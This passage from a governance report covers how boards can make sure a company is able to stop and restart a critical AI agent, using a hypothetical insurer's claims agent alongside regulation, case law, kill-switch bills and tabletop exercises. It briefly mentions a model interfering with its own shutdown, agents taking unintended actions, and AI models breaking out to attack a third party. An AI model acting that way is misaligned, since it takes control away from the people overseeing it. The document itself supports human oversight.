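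The boards were enthusiastic about AI's benefits, but many were still developing the technical knowledge to challenge managers about its risks. They relied too much on presentations and summaries from suppliers, who have little commercial reason to dwell on what happens when a customer switches their product off. They also gave too little attention to unpredictable model behaviour and the effect on critical operations.

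APRA set two minimum expectations for boards. Directors should know enough about AI to set strategy and challenge management. They should also oversee an AI strategy that fits the firm's risk appetite. Monitoring under that strategy should cover suppliers and include "clearly defined triggers aligned to resilience objectives", so that the firm can act in time when AI does not work as expected. For the insurer, a trigger might be the 2% error rate in its daily sample of payments.

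The letter is limited as evidence because it describes large institutions and uses words such as "few" and "some" instead of giving numbers of firms or percentages. It did not create a new standard, but APRA warned that it would take stronger supervisory action, and enforcement where appropriate, against firms that manage AI risks poorly. *APRA's AI letter* (Nixon, Newcomb and colleagues, 2026), an analysis from the law firm Clayton Utz, describes the letter as APRA's first published set of AI-specific expectations for boards and calls those expectations testable. Some are, since a firm either has an inventory of its AI uses or does not. A "credible" fallback is harder to test because APRA does not say how much work it must handle or for how long, which leaves the board to set those numbers.

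APRA then worked on frontier AI, meaning the most advanced models, with ASIC, Australia's regulator of companies and financial markets. ASIC had sent its own letter on 8 May, and the law firm Corrs reports in *APRA and ASIC's coordinated approach to frontier AI* that firms had to put it before their board and risk committees. In June and July the two regulators held nine roundtables with more than 380 organisations. Their joint paper, *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), is mostly about cyberattacks that AI makes faster, but it also covers AI agents that take unintended actions.

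An appendix lists questions that participants thought boards should ask, including whether the firm has made its main decisions on escalation, shutdown and recovery before an incident and whether it has tested them under pressure. If people would be debating these decisions for the first time during an incident, the firm should treat that as a priority gap. These are examples from a discussion, not binding requirements, but their inclusion in a supervisor's publication comes close to a request that firms rehearse the decision to stop. The appendix does not specify that the shutdown would be of an AI system.

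### Directors' duty of oversight in the US

In US company law, shareholders can sue directors who fail to oversee the business. Many large companies are incorporated in Delaware, whose courts developed this duty of oversight in a line of cases that began with *In re Caremark* (1996). Caremark was a healthcare company that paid about $250 million after an investigation into payments to doctors who referred patients to it. The judge thought the shareholders' claim against the directors was weak, but wrote that a board must try in good faith to ensure that the company has a system for giving the board the information it needs.

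Delaware's Supreme Court held in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006) that directors breach their duty of oversight if they utterly fail to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up and then consciously fail to monitor it. In both cases shareholders have to show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. Carelessness is not enough, so most of these claims fail.

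One exception is *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), which concerned Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose products caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers had received reports of contamination, but the board had no committee or regular procedure for hearing about food safety. The Delaware Supreme Court let the claim against the directors proceed because food safety was "mission critical" for a company that made only ice cream. In 2021 a lower court allowed a similar claim against Boeing's directors over the safety of the 737 MAX, after two crashes.

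Paying claims is arguably as central to the insurer as food safety was to Blue Bell. If the insurer were a Delaware company and its directors had never arranged to receive reports on the agent that handles every claim, shareholders could invoke *Marchand*. They could also argue that the board had ignored a warning if internal auditors had told it that the fallback did not work and the directors had knowingly done nothing.

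The duty probably doesn't reach much further. Delaware courts have been reluctant to hold directors liable for business risks when the company has broken no law. In 2022 a judge dismissed a claim against directors of the software company SolarWinds over a major cyberattack, although he thought the board's reporting arrangements were poor. An insurer that loses $2 million because it cannot stop its agent cheaply has probably just taken a bad business risk. A claim against its directors would be stronger if the agent were breaking the law on fair treatment of claimants and the directors knew that managers could not stop it. No Delaware court appears to have decided a case about a company's ability to stop its AI.

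The oversight duty concerns whether directors made a good-faith effort, not whether they succeeded. A board that runs a test, learns that the fallback handles 600 claims instead of 1,000 and pays for more training has made that effort. A cautious lawyer might worry that a failed test is a written warning that could be used as evidence against the directors, but the danger comes from failing to act on the result.

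Directors are easier to hold liable in Australia than under *Caremark*, which requires bad faith. Australian directors must exercise the care and diligence of a reasonable person, so a careless director could breach that duty while acting honestly. Corrs cites *ASIC v Bekier*, a 2026 Federal Court decision about directors of the casino company Star, as applying this standard to the oversight of non-financial risks, and argues that the standard therefore extends to AI.

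### Proposals to make developers stop

Several American proposals would create new powers to stop AI, but they concern the companies that develop the most powerful models. None had become law by early December 2026.

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would require developers to maintain the technical ability to shut down their models, cut off users' access or suspend particular accounts. It would apply to companies that earned at least $500 million in the previous year from offering others systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop. After a serious incident, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown, the Secretary of Homeland Security could order the developer to act. Defying an order could cost the developer $20 million a day. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the bill on 23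 July. It was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), and Lieu wanted it passed before the current Congress ends on 3 January, after which someone would have to reintroduce it.

Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would also require a kill switch in advanced models, but would let the developer decide whether to use it. On 16 September he asked the Senate to pass it by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. News' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Rand Paul objected, asking whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions. His objection blocked the request but did not defeat the bill. Tom Kean Jr introduced a House bill with the same name on 24 September. Democrats will control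 Congress from January, but Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on which ideas could make it into a final law.

California Governor Gavin Newsom's executive order of 18 September told officials and outside experts to recommend changes to state law within two months. It did not require anyone to install a kill switch (CBS News, *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation*). One idea the officials and experts had to consider was having an independent organisation continually verify that a developer's kill switch works, according to Random Lengths News' *Newsom Orders AI Oversight, Advances AI “Kill Switch”* (2026).

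The experts' report, released in November, recommends that developers of large systems show they can shut models down in an emergency, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*. It also recommends letting the state order a shutdown when a developer does not contain a dangerous system. UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models* adds that an order would take effect immediately, before any court reviewed it, but that officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removes the threat. The recommendations have no legal force. On 23 November, Newsom said his administration had drafted legislation and wanted lawmakers to pass it within 30 days, according to Saxena's *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*.

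### What a developer's stop does to its customers

These proposals would not require the insurer to install a switch, but they could make its agent stop without warning. If the government orders a developer to shut down the model the agent runs on, the agent stops, even if it has handled every claim correctly. The insurer's own monitoring would not reveal this in advance, because the cause could be an incident at another of the developer's customers.

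Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the developer would have to notify users of a shutdown order "to the extent practicable", with no minimum notice. The developer would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would then have five days to decide. The order would stay in force during that time. The first decision on an appeal might therefore not come until seven days after the shutdown, a day after the insurer's fallback reaches its limit.

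The bill partly accounts for this problem. When writing the detailed rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk to critical infrastructure, and milder measures such as slowing a model down or moving dependent work to a backup or an earlier version. An earlier version might spare the insurer disruption, if the insurer's agent works with that version. But the bill does not require the developer to keep any customer's operations running.

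Gary Barlet of Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a shutdown could disrupt customers' work overnight and cause economic harm if officials order it too readily or without clear standards. Darren Guccione of Keeper Security argues in the same article that customers are responsible for making sure that whatever depends on the model keeps working, and that smaller companies are more exposed because they can afford fewer alternatives. Both work for security vendors, but the restrictions on Claude Fable 5 show that the risk is real. As the government becomes better able to stop a dangerous model, that model's customers have a greater need for a fallback that does not use it.

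### What no rule yet requires

None of these rules appears to require a board to show that its company can deliberately stop a working AI process while keeping disruption within set limits. The AI Act will require some deployers to suspend a dangerous system, but not to rehearse doing so. The continuity rules require rehearsals, but a firm can satisfy them with scenarios such as a flooded data centre or a bankrupt supplier, in which nobody has to decide whether to stop an AI process. No rule sets a maximum time for making that decision.

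None of the rules specifically requires a company to keep enough people who can do the work without AI after an agent is stopped, or to prove that it can find and correct the agent's past decisions. They also don't address political disruption, so a firm could pass every required test even if its brokers would force it to restart the agent within days.

A single detailed rule may not be the best way to fill these gaps. A fixed limit on downtime that suits emergency housing claims would be far too strict for a tool that summarises meetings, and Paul's question about prescription software shows how easily a broad mandate could cover systems it was never meant for. A supervisor could instead require firms to include a deliberate stop of a critical AI process among their test scenarios, and let each board set the limits. Boards of firms under the British, EU or Australian rules already have to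 oversee continuity testing, so they can ask managers to test switching off the company's own agent next, without waiting for a new requirement.

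## Which questions should directors ask, and what evidence should they accept?

A board can learn a good deal about an AI process by questioning the executives who run it, before paying for any test. But poor answers often sound reassuring. For example, an executive can truthfully say "we monitor the agent continuously" without knowing what monitoring result would lead anyone to stop it.

### Ten questions for executives

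The questions below are a synthesis, meant for a process the organisation depends on. The illustrative answers use the insurer's figures. The last column gives a document or measurement that would support the strong answer.

| Question | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which AI processes could we not stop for a week? | "We have an AI policy." | "Claims. The agent decides 4,000 a day and staff can cover 1,000." | A register of each process's volume, supplier and fallback |
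| 2. Who can stop it now, without asking anyone? | "The executive team would meet." | "The claims supervisor on duty. Here is tonight's name." | The duty rota, and a log showing that everyone on it has practised the stop |
| 3. Who can restart it? | "IT, once they've fixed it." | "Only the chief risk officer or a named deputy, in writing." | The signed restart record from the last stop |
| 4. What would make us stop it? | "We monitor it continuously." | "Errors in over 2% of the daily sample. The supervisor then has an hour to decide." | A log of alerts and what someone decided about each |
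| 5. What keeps running after we stop it? | "Nothing." | "Payments the bank has already accepted. We ask the bank to cancel them." | The bank's list of instructions it received after the last test stop |
| 6. What can't we undo? | "We can roll it back." | "Most overpayments, and any letter we have sent. We can reopen refusals." | A sample of old decisions that staff traced and corrected, with the time it took |
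| 7. Who does the work meanwhile? | "Staff will switch to manual." | "Fifty named assessors, at 1,000 claims a day, starting two days after the order." | Claims decided and errors missed at the last practice |
| 8. What would a three-day stop cost? | "A fortune." | "$165,000. Our limit is $1 million." | Finance's calculation, checked against the bill for the last stop |
| 9. Who would try to end the stop early? | "Everyone here puts safety first." | "Perhaps two of our five largest brokers. The other three have agreed to six days." | Broker contracts and executives' bonus terms |
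| 10. When did we last stop it, and what went wrong? | "We test regularly." | "In May. We paused it for four hours, then capped its payments for three days. Two assessors couldn't log in." | A dated report by someone outside the claims department |

Many boards would struggle with the first question. In a 2025 survey of US public company boards, only 21% had audited where their company uses AI, according to *Implementing AI Governance*, a guide from the directors' association NACD (Sandlin, Ludwig and van Giffen, 2025). The first question also keeps the exercise manageable, because directors need to ask the other nine only about the few processes it identifies, and not about a tool that summarises meetings, for example.

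According to AB magazine, published by the accountancy body ACCA, "continuous monitoring" is real oversight only if it comes with specific triggers for a person to intervene. The column in The Free Press Journal suggests useful follow-up questions: what does the company monitor, against which threshold, who watches it, and what decision follows a breach?

The strong answer to the last question describes a problem. A process that involves a bank, a model supplier and fifty people with other jobs is unlikely to stop perfectly the first time, so a report of no problems may mean the test was too easy.

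Directors can also ask several executives the same question separately. If the head of claims and the head of technology name different people who can stop the agent, the insurer has a problem that neither answer would have revealed alone.

### What the published lists leave out

The closest published list is *AI Governance in the Boardroom*, a set of checklists that Britain's Institute of Directors revised in 2025. It asks whether the company has a clear process for removing or pausing an AI system that proves harmful, and says there must be a "clear and tested mechanism to pause, remediate, or retire it". It also asks about thresholds for systems that drift or become unreliable. But it does not ask who would do the system's work during a pause, so a company could answer yes to every question and still have no fallback.

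The questions in KPMG's *When AI moves from assistant to actor* (2026) include whether management has identified and tested ways to override and shut down AI systems. In *Governing AI agents from the boardroom*, a checklist from the law firm MinterEllison, Evans, Gordon and colleagues (2026) ask whether the company could shut an agent down immediately. They say that doing so should take no specialist knowledge, that companies should test the shutdown as they test other continuity measures, and that they should have a back-up plan to keep serving customers.

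NACD's *Discussion Guide for Board Decisions on AI* (Touhill, 2026) asks what the company will do if its AI "fails or is unavailable", how that would affect the business, and how the company tests its plan B. These are good questions about the fallback, but they cover only cases where the AI has already stopped, not the decision to switch off a system that still appears to work. Sandlin and colleagues come closest to addressing that decision when they list reluctance to end underperforming pilots as a warning sign, though a pilot is much easier to end than a process that handles every claim.

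Two Australian guides give advice on fallback or rollback that their suggested board questions don't specifically cover. The Governance Institute of Australia's *Governance in the Age of Agentic AI* (2026) recommends kill switches, plans to suspend or roll back agents, and enough expert staff to cope with a rollback, but its closing questions for boards mention only the expertise to deal with incidents. *A Director's Guide to AI Governance* (2026), from the Australian Institute of Company Directors (AICD), tells boards to find out what fallback exists if a supplier's system fails, but its questions ask only in general terms about controls for the risks of agents. Even Bloch's *AI models broke out and attacked a third party*, a set of board questions prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, covers detecting attacks and limiting agents but doesn't ask how a company would stop its own agents.

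None of these lists appears to include a question about who may restart a process or who might force an early restart. Touhill's question about business impact comes closest to addressing the harm a stop would cause. These gaps are understandable, since most of the lists cover topics from privacy to return on investment in a few pages. A board could keep the general list it already uses and add the ten questions for its critical processes.

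### Who may stop the agent, and who may restart it

Responsibility for AI is often shared. In a survey of Australian business leaders reported by AICD, 52.9% named the chief executive as primarily responsible for the safe and lawful use of AI, 46.1% a technology executive and 21.8% the board, so many evidently named more than one. Shared responsibility may work for writing a policy, but one person needs to be able to order an emergency stop without anyone else's agreement.

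US rules for offshore oil and gas make it easier to stop work than to restart it. They give ordinary workers the authority to stop work when they see an imminent risk, as Reuters Events' *Personnel to get stop-work authority under strengthened SEMS II* describes. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *30 CFR 250.1930* (2013), anyone told to stop must comply immediately. Before work resumes, the person with "ultimate work authority" on the platform must determine that the danger has passed. That person must also record the decision in writing. OSHAcademy's *Introduction to SEMS II*, a training course on the rules, adds that a company should make clear at all times who holds this authority.

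Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA) takes a similar approach to algorithmic trading, in which software places orders on financial markets. Firms should have both manual and automatic controls that can stop trading, but the PRA expects a person to intervene before it restarts. The PRA (2018) also says the written procedure should name who has authority to restart trading and set out the factors to consider when deciding to stop or restart it.

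The insurer could divide authority as follows.

| Decision | Who may take it | Who must hear of it |
|---|---|---|
| Hold one claim | Any assessor | The supervisor, the same day |
| Pause or cap the agent | The claims supervisor or engineer on duty, or an automatic control | The head of claims, chief risk officer and fallback team at once; the bank and model supplier within the hour |
| Continue a pause beyond a day | The chief risk officer | The chief executive, the chair of the board's risk committee, the largest brokers and, where the rules require it, the regulator |
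| Restart | The chief risk officer or a named deputy, once the head of claims has accepted the remaining risk in writing | Everyone who heard of the pause |

The supervisor orders the pause first and then tells people about it, so an unanswered phone call cannot delay it. The head of claims must accept the remaining risk, following advice in The Free Press Journal that the business owner, not only the technical team, should do so before an AI system returns to autonomous work.

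The main reason for this arrangement is that an unnecessary pause does less harm than a late one. If a supervisor pauses the agent for an hour because of a false alarm, about 167 claims wait, and the agent's spare capacity clears them in roughly four hours. If the supervisor hesitates for an hour over a real fault, the agent handles 167 more claims that assessors may have to recheck, and some of the money will never be recovered. The supervisor is also likely to see the fault first. The decision to restart requires wider knowledge, such as whether engineers have found the cause and which payments went through, and there is usually time to gather it. That decision also comes under more pressure, because by then the queue is growing and brokers are calling.

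There is a serious case against giving junior staff this power. Restarting cost $60,000 in the earlier example, so twenty false alarms a year could cost $1.2 million if each required the full set of checks. A supervisor might also interrupt the customer chat service without knowing that it uses the same model connection. An offshore worker who stops a job may prevent a death, but stopping some AI processes is itself dangerous. A nervous junior employee could do great harm by switching off software that dispatches ambulances. Staff may also not use the power, because someone who expects blame for a false alarm will call the boss first.

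These objections are mostly reasons to adjust the arrangement. Where a full stop is dangerous, junior staff can be allowed to limit the process or switch it to a tested backup. The insurer can allow a quick restart, with lighter checks, if a pause proves to be a false alarm within an hour. It can also promise not to punish anyone who pauses the agent in good faith, and check whether it kept that promise to the last person who did. The arrangement names a deputy because a pause could outlast the fallback if only the chief risk officer can approve a restart and can't be reached.

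Directors should consider nights separately because the agent handles about 2,500 claims between 18:00 and 9:00, after the executives have gone home. If nobody in the claims department works at night, the insurer can pay someone to be on call, set the agent to pause automatically when errors exceed the limit, or hold all payments until morning. A director can check the on-call arrangement by asking an auditor to ring the number at 3:00.

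Suppose the supervisor pauses the agent and the head of claims, who owns the process, disagrees. Under the insurer's rules, the agent stays paused during the dispute. The head of claims can appeal to the chief risk officer, who must decide within, say, two hours and record the reasons. If the chief executive then wants to overrule the chief risk officer, the chair of the risk committee must be told before the agent restarts. A determined chief executive could still restart a faulty agent, but not without the chair's knowledge.

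The board should not make the emergency decision. The Institute of Directors says boards should keep a final veto over the continued use of an AI system, which they could use to retire an agent after repeated faults. The Institute also suggests an independent review committee with power to pause AI projects. Such a committee could stop a recruitment tool before its launch, but it would be too slow to stop an agent that is already overpaying customers.

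### How much each kind of evidence is worth

The usual kinds of evidence that the insurer can stop its agent are, from weakest to strongest, an executive's assertion, a written plan, a tabletop exercise, a technical test and a live stop.

An executive's assertion shows only what the executive believes. According to *APRA's AI governance wake-up call for financial services leaders*, a summary by the accounting and consulting firm EY, APRA's finding that boards rely too heavily on suppliers also covers assurances from managers. A written plan is better evidence because someone has had to name the people and the steps, and a director can check whether those people still work there. KPMG argues that management should be able to demonstrate that oversight works in practice, not only in policy. KPMG and EY are right on this point, although both sell assurance services and so have an interest in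 asking for more proof.

A tabletop exercise shows whether people understand the plan and agree on who decides. In a technical test, engineers operate the controls, perhaps on a copy of the agent, and measure the result. FinanceFeeds reports that the PRA expects trading firms to run such tests periodically and to include the speed of the procedure. But a technical test involves no customers or fallback staff, so only a live stop shows whether fifty assessors can find their logins, open the queue and decide 1,000 claims a day.

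The ranking has exceptions. A tabletop exercise with the right executives shows who has authority better than a perfect technical test does. A signed broker contract can be stronger evidence than a short live pause that the broker never noticed. A live stop can also be too small to prove much. Stopping the agent for ten minutes at night would mainly show that the switch works, which a technical test could have shown more easily.

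Weak evidence can also be enough to establish a failure, but proving that a stop would go well takes much more. If the written plan relies on a fallback manager who left last year, the insurer can tell it has a problem without a live test.

Evidence also goes out of date. EY considers checks at a single point in time poorly suited to AI systems that keep changing. The Governance Institute of Australia recommends deciding in advance which changes to an agent should trigger a new assessment. The insurer might repeat its tests every year, and sooner if it changes the model, gives the agent new powers, changes supplier or loses more than five of the fifty assessors.

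### A grid for the results

The board can record the results in a nine-cell grid, with the three ways of stopping the process as rows and the three kinds of disruption as columns. This grid is a synthesis. The insurer's version is based on a hypothetical fault that takes three days to repair and the dollar costs given earlier. In May the insurer paused its agent for four hours and then capped its payments for three days without warning the assessors. Emergency housing claims were exempt from the cap.

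| | Operational | Financial | Political |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pause** the agent for three days | **Fail.** Emergency housing claims would wait two days; the limit is one | **Pass.** $165,000; the limit is $1 million | **Not known.** Two of the five largest brokers have not agreed to a suspension |
| **Limit** its payments for three days | **Pass.** In May, larger claims waited up to two days; the limit is five | **Pass.** $46,000 | **Pass.** In May, no broker gave notice and no assessor refused the work |
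| **Reverse** 1,000 suspect decisions | **Not known.** Nobody has tried to list every claim that one version of the agent handled | **Not known.** Finance has not estimated compensation for wrongly refused claims | **Fail.** In a tabletop exercise, the head of sales held up repayment letters all afternoon; the limit is an hour |

A cell passes if the board set its threshold before the test, the result stays within that threshold, and the evidence is recent and strong enough. For operational disruption, the evidence must come from a live test that included the fallback. For financial disruption, an estimate is enough if the limit is several times higher. For example, the three-day pause could cost six times finance's estimate and still be just under $1 million. For political disruption, the board needs signed agreements or experience of a real stop.

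A cell fails if credible evidence of any rank shows disruption above the threshold. A cell that neither passes nor fails is "not known", including any cell for which the board never set a threshold. Each "not known" cell needs a named person to find the answer by a set date. If the date passes without an answer, the cell fails, because otherwise executives would have good reason to prefer "not known" to a test they might not pass.

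A row passes only if all three of its cells pass, since an affordable stop is not much use if brokers would reverse it. The insurer can therefore rely on limiting its agent, but not yet on pausing it or correcting its past decisions. A total score of four passes out of nine would be less useful to the board, because the cap may not catch the next fault. The process passes when every row does. A board that decides to keep running a process with a failed row should record the reason, the date by which managers will fix it, and any limits on the agent until then.

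Filling in the grid reveals a problem that the five-day limit hid. The fallback takes two days to start, but the limit for a family with a flooded home is one day. At 200 such claims a day and 20 claims per assessor, ten assessors who could start the same day would be enough, provided that they can pick out the urgent claims. Keeping ten on call costs much less than keeping all fifty. The missing information is fairly quick to obtain. An engineer could spend an afternoon trying to list the claims handled by last month's version of the agent, which would show whether the insurer's logs are any good.

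### How executives could game the test

Executives who want to pass this test can usually do so without lying. Sandlin and colleagues warn of "circular governance", in which the people under oversight set its terms. Executives could do that here by choosing the test's scope or thresholds.

A narrow scope leaves out the difficult parts. Managers could test the model but not the payments already at the bank, or run the test on a quiet Sunday in spring instead of in the week after a storm. They could have the ten fastest assessors work for a day and multiply the result by five. If they had told the assessors about the May test three weeks ahead, the results would not have shown the two-day delay in starting the fallback or the failure on emergency housing.

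A generous threshold can be harder to spot, especially if the number stays the same. Suppose managers persuade the board to apply the five-day limit to the average wait instead of the longest wait. If the agent stopped for ten days and the fallback started at once, some customers would wait 7.5 days. But the average wait across the 120,000 claims that arrive in a month would be about 3.1 days, so the insurer would pass the test. Managers could also raise the limit after seeing the result, arguing that customers did not seem to mind.

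An executive who does not want a live test may instead exaggerate the disruption, saying that even an hour's pause would be ruinous. The board can accept that claim, record the process as a fail, and apply the resulting limits on the agent until someone produces better figures. This gives executives a reason to make their estimates accurate.

Internal audit can prevent much of this, since its staff do not run the claims process and should report to the board's audit committee. Auditors can choose the day of the test without telling the claims department, draw the assessors' names at random, and compare the test's scope with the register of AI processes. They can ask the bank directly which payments arrived after the stop. They can also keep a dated copy of the thresholds, so that any change after a test needs a board vote and a reason in the minutes. The Governance Institute of Australia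 recommends that internal audit treat AI agents as a governance matter and not purely a technical one, and regularly test whether they stay within the authority the company has given them. It also suggests outside assurance for riskier uses.

Internal auditors can establish whether a test was fair, but the board has to decide whether five days is too long for a customer to wait. Auditors may also lack the skill to notice that engineers left a backup model out of the test, and EY advises firms to improve their auditors' knowledge of AI. Because auditors are employees, they too may choose an easy time for the test, such as a quiet Sunday, if the chief executive can cut their budget or block their promotion. The audit committee should therefore approve both the audit budget and the chief auditor's pay.

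## How is a tabletop exercise on stopping an AI process run?

A tabletop exercise is one way for the insurer's board to find out how people would behave, including whether the claims supervisor would pause the agent while the head of claims objected. An auditor can count assessors and read broker contracts but can't learn this from documents. During the exercise, the facilitator gives participants new information at set times, and each piece, known as an inject, should force a decision.

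### How it differs from a cyberattack exercise

Many companies already rehearse for hackers. Brown warns directors that AI incidents do not look like cybersecurity incidents, and that rehearsing for the wrong scenario could leave a board unprepared. *AI Incident Management*, a set of NIST workshop slides (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), proposes treating attacks on AI separately from "AI-induced" incidents. In an attack, someone compromises the system, for example by stealing the model or corrupting its data. An AI-induced incident is one where the system causes harm through misuse or malfunction, without a break-in. In-Q-Tel examined 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found no attacker in 95% of them. That sample predates most AI agents, and companies may have kept some attacks quiet, but it suggests that an exercise built around a hacker would miss the more common kind of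 incident.

When there is no attacker, the system may be doing what managers told it to do, so no security alarm goes off. People may also disagree about whether there is any harm. A stolen customer database is clearly a breach, but two experienced assessors can disagree about whether a payment was too high. In-Q-Tel says it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong, and recommends writing a plan before each system goes into use for what to do with it in the meantime.

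The organisation may also be reluctant to lose the system. Several executives at the insurer would argue for keeping the agent, though none would argue for letting a hacker stay. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes this reluctance among senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France. In each country, 15 to 20 officials played cabinet members during a wave of cyberattacks by criminals using a fictional AI model called FlowGPT. The government in the scenario had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, so acting against the developer meant admitting a failure and turning on a strategic asset. An executive who championed the claims agent would be in a similar position.

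For attacks involving AI, the insurer can probably adapt its existing procedures, reusing the contact lists and reporting lines in its cyber plan. Lucas suspects the same in *Thoughts*, a blog post about a US government exercise, which asks whether an AI security incident is really different from an ordinary one. But the cyber plan won't help anyone decide whether to stop an agent that is following its instructions, so that decision needs its own exercise.

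### What existing exercises have published

That four-hour CISA exercise on a cyberattack was the first of two that the agency ran through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, its partnership with industry. More than 50 experts took part at Microsoft's offices in Virginia on 13 June 2024, according to Axios' *Microsoft, OpenAI, Nvidia join feds for first AI attack simulation* (2024). An official said the exercise had helped CISA learn whom to contact at each company and helped the companies learn whom to contact in government.

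AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure took part in the second exercise, which tested a draft playbook for sharing information about AI incidents. CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series* lists the first exercise's scenario as a resource, but not the second's. No after-action report on either appears to be public, although the agency publishes such reports on other exercises, such as *Cyber Storm IX* (2024). Both exercises were about cooperation between companies and government, so they offer little to a board that wants to know whether its own company could stop an agent. The lesson about contacts still applies, since the insurer needs to know who at its model supplier would answer a call on a Friday afternoon.

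The "AI Interrupted" exercise, from the non-profit Global Resilience Federation, comes closer to the board's question. Notices from Holland & Knight, a law firm that supplied one of the panellists, list sessions on 2 April 2026 (*AI Interrupted*, 2026) and 24 June. Global Resilience Federation's *Operational Resilience Series* (2026) describes a three-hour, panel-led discussion in which participants receive new information in real time. They identify where they depend on AI and where their oversight of agents has gaps. They also test "minimum viable service levels", the least service a company must keep providing during a disruption. No results appear to be public. After an earlier exercise on disruption to US bank payments, which about 700 people from financial institutions attended, the Global Resilience Federation (2024) offered its after-action report by email.

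The Business Continuity Institute's *AI Incident Response Live Crisis Exercise*, scheduled for 9 June 2026, has the setting most like this one. Each participant plays the business continuity manager of a British insurer where someone has misused an approved AI tool in the claims process and exposed customers' data. Containing the breach slows claims and payments, so participants have to deal with the harm a stop causes. But the incident begins with a clear breach, so deciding to act is easier than it would be with an agent that is mostly right. Again, no results appear to be public.

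Shamir and colleagues published their lessons. Officials who had no agreed threshold for a national crisis spent time debating what they were facing instead of responding. They also had no independent way to assess the model, so they relied on what its developer chose to tell them. The players were government officials, but a board can apply both lessons when it designs its own exercise.

### Setting up the exercise

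The design below is a synthesis, and its figures and results are invented. The first step is to choose one AI process. Directors should make that choice, because executives might offer one that is easy to stop. CISA's *Exercise Planner Handbook* (2023) recommends starting at least three months before the exercise.

The board then sets the thresholds and records them in its minutes before anyone writes a scenario. The insurer already has most of them. Emergency housing claims may wait one day and other claims five days, a stop may cost up to $1 million, and objections may delay an order by no more than an hour. The supervisor has an hour to decide after a trigger. The board has never limited how long staff can take to correct past decisions, so it now requires them to find and write to every affected customer within 30 days.

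Next come the roles.

| Role | Who | Task |
|---|---|---|
| Players | Claims supervisor, duty engineer, chief risk officer, heads of claims, sales and technology, operations director | Decide what they would do in their own jobs |
| Defender of the agent | A finance manager who knows what the agent saves | Argue against stopping it |
| Facilitator | A manager from outside the claims department | Deliver the injects and keep time |
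| Outside voices | One of the planners | Answer as the bank, supplier, brokers and regulator |
| Recorders | Two internal auditors | Write down decisions and times |
| Observers | Two directors, including the chair of the risk committee | Watch, and take only the decisions that belong to the board |

CISA's handbook says that planners should not be players, since they know what is coming, and that players must have the authority to speak for their part of the organisation. The defender, who argues against the stop, is an addition to the usual roles. An operations director whose bonus depends on the agent may say little in front of directors and then object forcefully during a real stop, but a colleague with less at stake can make the same case openly. The defender should use true figures, or the other players will dismiss the argument as part of the game.

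Directors choose the process, set the limits and later approve the repairs, while executives handle the incident. If directors give advice during the exercise, executives will wait for it, and the recorders won't learn how long executives take on their own. However, Brown wants exercises to test escalation triggers, documentation and how board committees make decisions, so at least one inject should reach the chair of the risk committee. NACD's *Board-Level AI Crisis Preparedness Dinner* suggests that directors ask how quickly managers could brief them, and the recorders can time that briefing.

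A useful inject contains a fact, a time and a decision that someone has to make. Participants told that "the agent has made some errors" can simply discuss it, but they have to decide something if told "Two of today's 100 sampled payments are wrong, and you have until 10:00." Some injects should be incomplete or contradict earlier ones. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Responding to the Unknown* (2025) describes an exercise in which participants had only ambiguous intelligence that an AI developer might have lost control of a system. One participant said there was "no plan, no manual" for it. The planners should write down the answer they expect to each inject and keep half a dozen spare questions in case a discussion finishes early.

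Advice differs on whether to put players under time pressure. CISA's handbook describes a tabletop exercise as informal and "stress-free", and encourages players to take their time. NACD Northern California's *The Modern Crisis Landscape* recommends high-pressure exercises that simulate imperfect conditions. An unhurried discussion is better for finding gaps in a plan, but it cannot show how long people take to decide, and deciding was by far the longest part of stopping the agent in the earlier example. The insurer therefore runs its injects in real time and holds the unhurried discussion afterwards. Its three scenarios take 60, 100 and 50 minutes, and half an hour of discussion brings the total to four hours, plus breaks. The facilitator delivers the opening inject by phoning the supervisor, who then has to find the others, because starting with everyone in the room would make the response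 seem faster than it would really be.

For each decision, the recorders write down what it was, who made it, what prompted it, how the group reached it and what followed, as CISA's *Facilitator / Evaluator Handbook* (2020) advises. The insurer's auditors also note the time and anyone who objected. They must not prompt the players or answer questions for them.

### Wrong payments found today

The first scenario starts at 9:00 on a Monday. The insurer's reviewers check 100 payments a day, and the rule is to act when more than 2% are wrong.

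| Minute | Inject | Decision it forces |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Two of today's 100 sampled payments are too high | Does exactly 2% count, and who decides? |
| 10 | Two assessors disagree about whether one of them is wrong | Act now, or wait for another sample? |
| 20 | Engineers need three days. Finance supplies the costs of pausing the agent and of capping its payments | Pause or limit? |
| 35 | The agent is following an instruction that managers approved yesterday: accept one repair quote instead of two. It affects 400 claims a day | Is this a fault, and would a narrower limit be enough? |
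| 50 | A large broker asks the head of sales to let its customers' claims through | Who may change the order? |

The sample is too small to settle the argument. With two errors in 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, or between about 10 and 280 wrong payments a day. The reviewers would need until tomorrow to check another sample. If the true rate is 2% and the average overpayment is $500, the agent would overpay by another $40,000 in that time. The facilitator should make a group that asks for more data acknowledge that it has in effect decided to let the agent run for another day.

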